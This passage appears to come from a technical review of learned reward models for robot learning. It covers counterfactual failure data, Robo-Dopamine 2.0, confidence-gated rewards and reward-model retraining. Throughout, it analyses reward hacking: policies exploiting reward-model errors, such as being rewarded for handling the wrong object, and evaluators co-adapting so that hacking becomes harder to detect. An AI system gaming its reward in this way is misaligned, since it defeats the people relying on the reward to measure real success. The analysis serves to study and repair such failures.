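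Someone also has to tell the simulator which objects the instruction names, which is easy for "open the middle drawer" but harder for "clear the table". The reward model never receives images showing that unnamed objects have moved, so it can't penalise the robot for knocking them over. Tasks that require the robot to move an obstacle first could also cause trouble, since re-rendering would put the obstacle back.

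### How widely the results apply

The full-policy experiments cover two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward. Only the drawer task has a test on a real robot, with three trained policies per reward. RoboReward-8B and the version of Robometer with step penalties each have results for one drawer layout.

Both tasks also place a wrong object close to the right one, and the starting policies already chose it in 14 to 20 percent of attempts. This rate matters because the formula multiplies the starting probability of each behaviour. If a policy almost never touches the wrong object, a high score for doing so has little effect, at least early in training. Each policy was trained for a single task. General robot policies such as π0 have seen far more objects and instructions, and may make this mistake less often to begin with, or in different situations. The size of the increase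 could therefore be very different in other settings, even if the reward model makes the same scoring error.

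## Three repairs: counterfactual failures, doubt about unfamiliar input and retraining

Re-rendering, the repair in *CriticHack*, also reduced wrong-object failures on a real robot, but the policies had learned in a simulator. Engineers whose robots learn directly in the real world need other repairs. They can train the reward model on more failures, withhold reward when the camera images look unfamiliar, or retrain the reward model as the policy changes. Researchers tried all three in 2026, and their policies usually succeeded more often. But they counted only successes, which can rise along with wrong-object failures, as happened on the drawer task.

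### Which failures are worth collecting

*The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, November 2026) compares four sources of counterfactual failures, which are failed attempts at tasks that the reward model also sees done correctly. It uses five tasks for a Franka arm, including taking the lid off a pot, pouring from a cup and stacking cups.

| Source | How the team made the episodes | Episodes per task | Main cost |
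|---|---|---|---|
| Guided arm | A person moves the arm through a failure, resets the objects and has the robot replay it | 5 | The most operator and robot time |
| Policy attempts | The policy π0 tries the task | 20 | About half the collection time of guiding the arm |
| Human video | A person fails on purpose, by hand | 20 | Operator time, but no robot |
| Simulation | A program alters a successful demonstration | 30 | Building the scene once |

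To simulate a failure, the program replays one success and changes a single stage of it. It can make seven kinds of change, such as leaving the gripper open, releasing the object too early or aiming beside the goal, but none makes the robot handle the wrong object. The program runs each altered attempt in two simulators and gives 0.2 points for each of five milestones reached in order. It keeps only attempts that fail in both simulators, earn the same score in both and end in a stable state. From these, it selects 29 failures per task that look different from one another and cover a range of failure types and scores. People scored the other three sources on the same scale.

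The team adapted Robometer separately to each source and then used each version to train π0 with DSRL on three of the tasks. The reward combined Robometer's progress score with a person's judgment of whether the episode had succeeded. In 20 trials per task, policies trained with the original Robometer succeeded 40 percent of the time on average, while those trained with the adapted versions averaged between 60 and 73.3 percent, depending on the source. Guiding the arm gave the best result, with 44 successes in 60 trials against 36 for the worst source, but a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eight if the sources were equally good.

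Part of the improvement came from fixing one faulty reward. On the cup-stacking task, some cups were already stacked at the start, and the original Robometer gave a progress score of about 0.5 before anything had moved. Training on that reward cut the policy's success rate from 45 to 5 percent. The comparison also lacks a version of Robometer adapted only to successful demonstrations of the five tasks, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the tasks and the camera view rather than from the failures.

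More failures didn't always help. On stored episodes, ten policy attempts per task were as useful as five guided ones, but twenty made Robometer worse than it was without adaptation. Simulated failures helped up to ten per task, but with 25 or 30 the model performed worse than the original. Larger datasets also meant longer training, so the decline could come from too much training on a narrow set of tasks. Realistic graphics made no difference with five simulated failures per task. With ten, failures rendered realistically improved the model, while plainly rendered ones made it worse than the original.

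The policies improved more reliably than one would expect from the offline scores. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues tested the reward models on 250 stored episodes from two other policies and compared the results with robot success for 15 combinations of reward model and task. The correlation was 0.40 for ranking attempts and 0.24 for separating successes from failures, but with so few combinations, neither is distinguishable from zero. The offline test did expose the broken cup-stacking reward, but it was little help in choosing among the others. The team had nevertheless used it to decide how much data to take from each source.

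The failures barely helped GVL, which prompts a VLM for progress scores without training it. This seems to conflict with the gain of about 10 percent that Tian and colleagues got from showing GVL failures with scores. But Tian and colleagues used GPT-5 and gave a score for each moment of the failure, while Thiruvenkadam and colleagues used GPT-4o and gave one score per episode.

### Robo-Dopamine 2.0: history and edited failures

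A robot that inserts the same block four times passes through nearly identical scenes at different stages of the task. The first Robo-Dopamine compares a "before" image with an "after" image, and those two images can't show which insertion is under way. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, August 2026) adds two grids of up to nine earlier frames each, one from before the first image and one from between the two images. During a live attempt, the frames come from that attempt, so the model never receives future frames.

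The second addition is a set of artificial failures. An image-editing model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, alters frames from successful episodes. Some edits turn the success into a failure by putting the wrong object or nothing in the gripper, making the robot fail to let go, or replacing the target with something else. Other edits change only irrelevant details, such as the background or the colour of an object not involved in the task.

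If the original frame is 40 percent of the way through the task, an irrelevant edit keeps the label 0.4 and a failure edit gets −0.4. Suppose a robot at 0.4 swaps the right cup for the wrong one. An accurate model's score falls to −0.4, and since the reward is the change in score (ignoring discounting), the robot loses 0.8. If it then carries the wrong cup towards the tray, the score falls further, to say −0.8, and the robot loses another 0.4. An ordinary progress model might well reward that movement. If the robot goes back and picks up the right cup, it regains what it lost.

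Nothing in the model measures whether a live image is unfamiliar, although the title calls it "OOD-aware", short for out-of-distribution. The model estimates progress from the start, from the goal and from the previous moment, and averages the three. If the estimate from the start is negative, it treats the scene as a failure and the reward falls. This should work for failures that resemble the edited ones, but the model also scores any other kind of unfamiliar scene, and the robot receives the resulting reward.

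Xu and colleagues tested the two additions separately. The simulated tasks were placing a cup, putting a container on a plate and handing over a block. On the real robot, one arm had to fit a block with four holes onto four pegs, four times in a row. All versions also received a reward for real success.

| Reward | Simulated success | Real insertions, out of 80 | All four completed, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
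| Success signal only | 85.8% | 48 | 8 |
| With a reward model, neither addition | 72.2% | 46 | 7 |
| With history | 75.1% | 67 | 13 |
| With edited images | 80.6% | 50 | 9 |
| With both | 86.8% | 71 | 15 |

History accounts for nearly all of the real-robot gain. Adding the edited images produced only four more insertions, with or without history, a difference chance could easily explain. This is unsurprising because the task was designed around repetition and gave the robot little opportunity to choose a wrong object. In simulation, the edited images mattered more than history. Policies with the full model were also trained less than those with only the success signal (300 rounds against 1,000 in simulation, and 200 episodes against 300 on the robot). The simulated comparison doesn't include the success signal after 300 rounds, so it can't show how much time the reward model saved.

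The stored test episodes include wrong-object failures, but the results combine them with the other failure edits, and the same editing process made both the training and test images. Xu and colleagues counted only successes for the trained policies, so it is unknown whether these policies handle the wrong object less often. The method also requires a lot of computation. Training one reward model took about 20 hours on eight H100 processors, and each altered frame needed a separate editing request for each camera.

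### Withholding reward when the model is in doubt

The first Robo-Dopamine does have a way to react to unfamiliar input. Tan and colleagues observed that progress estimated from the start (F) and progress estimated from the goal (B) tend to agree in familiar scenes and diverge in unfamiliar ones. An optional check turns the disagreement into a weight between 0 and 1:

w = exp(−α [(B − F) / M]²)

Here M is the average of the two estimates, and α sets how strict the check is. The model then updates its progress score P using M and its estimate D of the change since the last step:

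new P = old P + (w / 2)(M − old P + D)

If α = 1, the old score is 0.3 and D = 0.2, then F = 0.55 and B = 0.45 give a weight of 0.96 and raise the score to 0.49. If F is 0.8 and B is 0.2, their average is still 0.5, but the weight drops to 0.24 and the score rises only to 0.35. With complete disagreement the score would hardly move, so the robot would gain almost nothing from the unfamiliar scene. Tan and colleagues didn't include the check in their tests of individual components, and Robo-Dopamine 2.0 uses the plain average instead.

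Better evidence comes from *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a simpler system that compares the robot's attempt with one successful demonstration and uses no written instruction. It matches the last five frames of the attempt with the most similar part of the demonstration. If the match is too weak, the progress score doesn't change. If the match is strong enough and lies further along the demonstration than any earlier match, the robot receives a reward of 1.

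In one pair of cloth-folding attempts, the failure earned half as much reward as the success with the confidence requirement, and 1.89 times as much without it. On two simulated tasks, removing the requirement made policies worse. Making it too strict also made them worse, because it then blocked rewards for useful progress.

The same rule can under-reward a new correct solution. Suppose the demonstration folds the left side of a shirt first, but the robot finds that starting with the right side works better. The middle of its attempt may match nothing in the demonstration, so it earns no reward there. When the shirt matches the demonstration again, the robot gets a single reward of 1, however far its progress has jumped. A robot that copies the demonstrated order collects a reward at each new stage. Training may therefore favour the demonstrated method even if the new one is more reliable.

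Tan and colleagues' check would mostly delay the credit, because the score catches up once the two estimates agree again. The danger is greatest when the final scene itself looks unfamiliar. Their robots get the completion reward when the progress score reaches 0.95, and the check may keep the score from ever reaching that threshold. A success signal from a person or a sensor would solve this, but it would require the labels that the reward model was supposed to replace.

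RARM does tolerate some variation. When the team pushed the simulated arm 10 centimetres off course mid-attempt, the success rate of RARM's policy fell from 95.6 to 78.9 percent, and that of the policy trained with Robometer fell from 48.8 to 34.7 percent. On a real two-armed robot, after 90 practice episodes, RARM's policy succeeded at folding clothes in 25 of 30 trials, compared with 9 for Robometer and 7 for a plain success signal. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the confidence requirement, because RARM also had a demonstration of the task. Yang and colleagues leave substantially different solutions as an open problem. In the real-robot trials, they too counted only successes.

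Doubt about unfamiliar input probably wouldn't have prevented the wrong-drawer failures in *CriticHack*, because an open upper drawer is an ordinary sight. A reward model can be confident about such a scene and still fail to account for the word "middle" in the instruction.

### Retraining on the policy's new episodes

AGILE updated its reward model while the policy was learning, and DeepMind collected new human marks between its two rounds of tower building. In September 2026, *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* tested a version of this retraining that needs only the outcome of each episode. Its reward model, eVTA₀, is a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL with four billion parameters. It uses a short window of recent images to estimate the probability that the attempt will succeed.

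The final moment of an episode is labeled with the outcome, normally 1 for success and 0 for failure. For each earlier moment, the target is the estimate that a slowly updated copy of the model makes after seeing one more image. This works because the current probability of success must equal the average of the probabilities that could follow. Suppose a robot has just closed its gripper on a carrot, and the next image is equally likely to show a firm grip or a slipping one. If the chance of success is 90 percent with a firm grip and 10 percent with a slipping one, the current chance is 50 percent.

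Labelling every moment with the final outcome would also be correct on average, but the labels would be noisier. On successful demonstrations in LIBERO, the simulated household tasks, scores from the step-by-step method had a correlation of 0.84 with frame order, compared with 0.37 for the simpler labels. The simpler labels gave slightly more accurate estimates at the end of an episode.

The probability of success depends on the policy. A clumsy robot might finish 20 percent of the time from a position where a skilled one finishes 90 percent. A fixed model that predicts this probability therefore goes out of date as the policy improves, even if the policy never exploits the model's errors.

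The real-robot experiment had two rounds. The team recorded 50 attempts by the starting policy, trained eVTA₀ on them, and used its scores to train the policy on the recordings. The team then recorded 50 attempts by the improved policy, updated eVTA₀ and trained the policy again. For comparison, the team trained one reward model on all 100 recordings and used it, unchanged, to train a policy. Both approaches used the same data and amount of training.

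One task was to pick a carrot off a moving conveyor and put it on a plate. The other was to place one shuttlecock on top of another. The unfamiliar conditions included new positions, distances, rotations and colours.

| Policy | Carrot, all trials | Carrot, unfamiliar conditions | Shuttlecock, all trials | Shuttlecock, unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 32/50 | 8/25 | 30/50 | 9/20 |
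| After round 1 | 35/50 | 10/25 | 38/50 | 12/20 |
| After round 2 | 42/50 | 17/25 | 43/50 | 16/20 |
| Fixed reward model | 36/50 | 12/25 | 39/50 | 13/20 |

The improvement over the starting policy is convincing. The advantage over the fixed reward model is less certain, at 85 successes in 100 trials against 75 in 100. Two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about one time in thirteen. Four of the six extra carrot successes came from five trials with the carrot placed far away.

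The paper credits the advantage to the updated reward, but the policies also followed different training schedules. The policy with the updated reward trained in two stages, the second starting from an already improved policy, while the policy with the fixed reward trained once from the beginning. A cleaner test would keep both policy stages and freeze the reward model after the first. The paper also reports only successes, so its results don't show whether retraining removed any particular error.

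### Where the new labels come from

Retraining corrects an error only if the new labels don't contain it. Suppose eVTA₀ gives high scores to attempts that open the wrong drawer. If a person labels those attempts as failures, the next update should lower their scores. If eVTA₀ labelled them, it would mark them as successes, be retrained on its own mistake and reward the policy for repeating it.

eVTA₀ takes its outcome labels from outside the model. A simulator can supply them automatically, while on a real robot a person presumably has to judge each attempt. That is far cheaper than marking every moment, but it isn't free, and the cost returns with every round. *EvoHIL* (2026) reduces the extra work by reusing confirmations of success that people already give during training. It treats other examples as provisional, weak negatives. That could bring back AGILE's problem of successes labelled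 as failures, although giving these examples less weight should limit the damage.

One part of eVTA₀'s training could let an error reinforce itself. The training gives failed episodes targets between 0 and 1, so that a robot that ran out of time just before finishing isn't treated like one that never moved. A separate pretrained model measures how similar each failure is to a success, and more similar failures get higher targets. An attempt that opens the wrong drawer may be similar enough to get a high target. The policy would then open that drawer more often, which would add more such episodes to the next round. The experiments didn't test for this. Giving every known wrong-object failure a target of 0 would remove the risk.

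Human labels can contain errors too. If people judge from the robot's viewpoint, as the Playhouse raters did, retraining can teach the reward model to accept objects that look in place only from that viewpoint. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns of this kind of outcome, in which the policy and its evaluator adapt to each other and the reward hacking becomes harder to detect.

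For wrong-object failures, retraining still looks more promising than a check for unfamiliar images. In *CriticHack*, a small classifier trained on labelled attempts stopped the increase, and a policy that starts opening the wrong drawer produces more of the examples such a classifier needs. To test this, researchers could run eVTA₀'s loop on the drawer task with plain failure labels and count how often the robot opens each drawer after each round.
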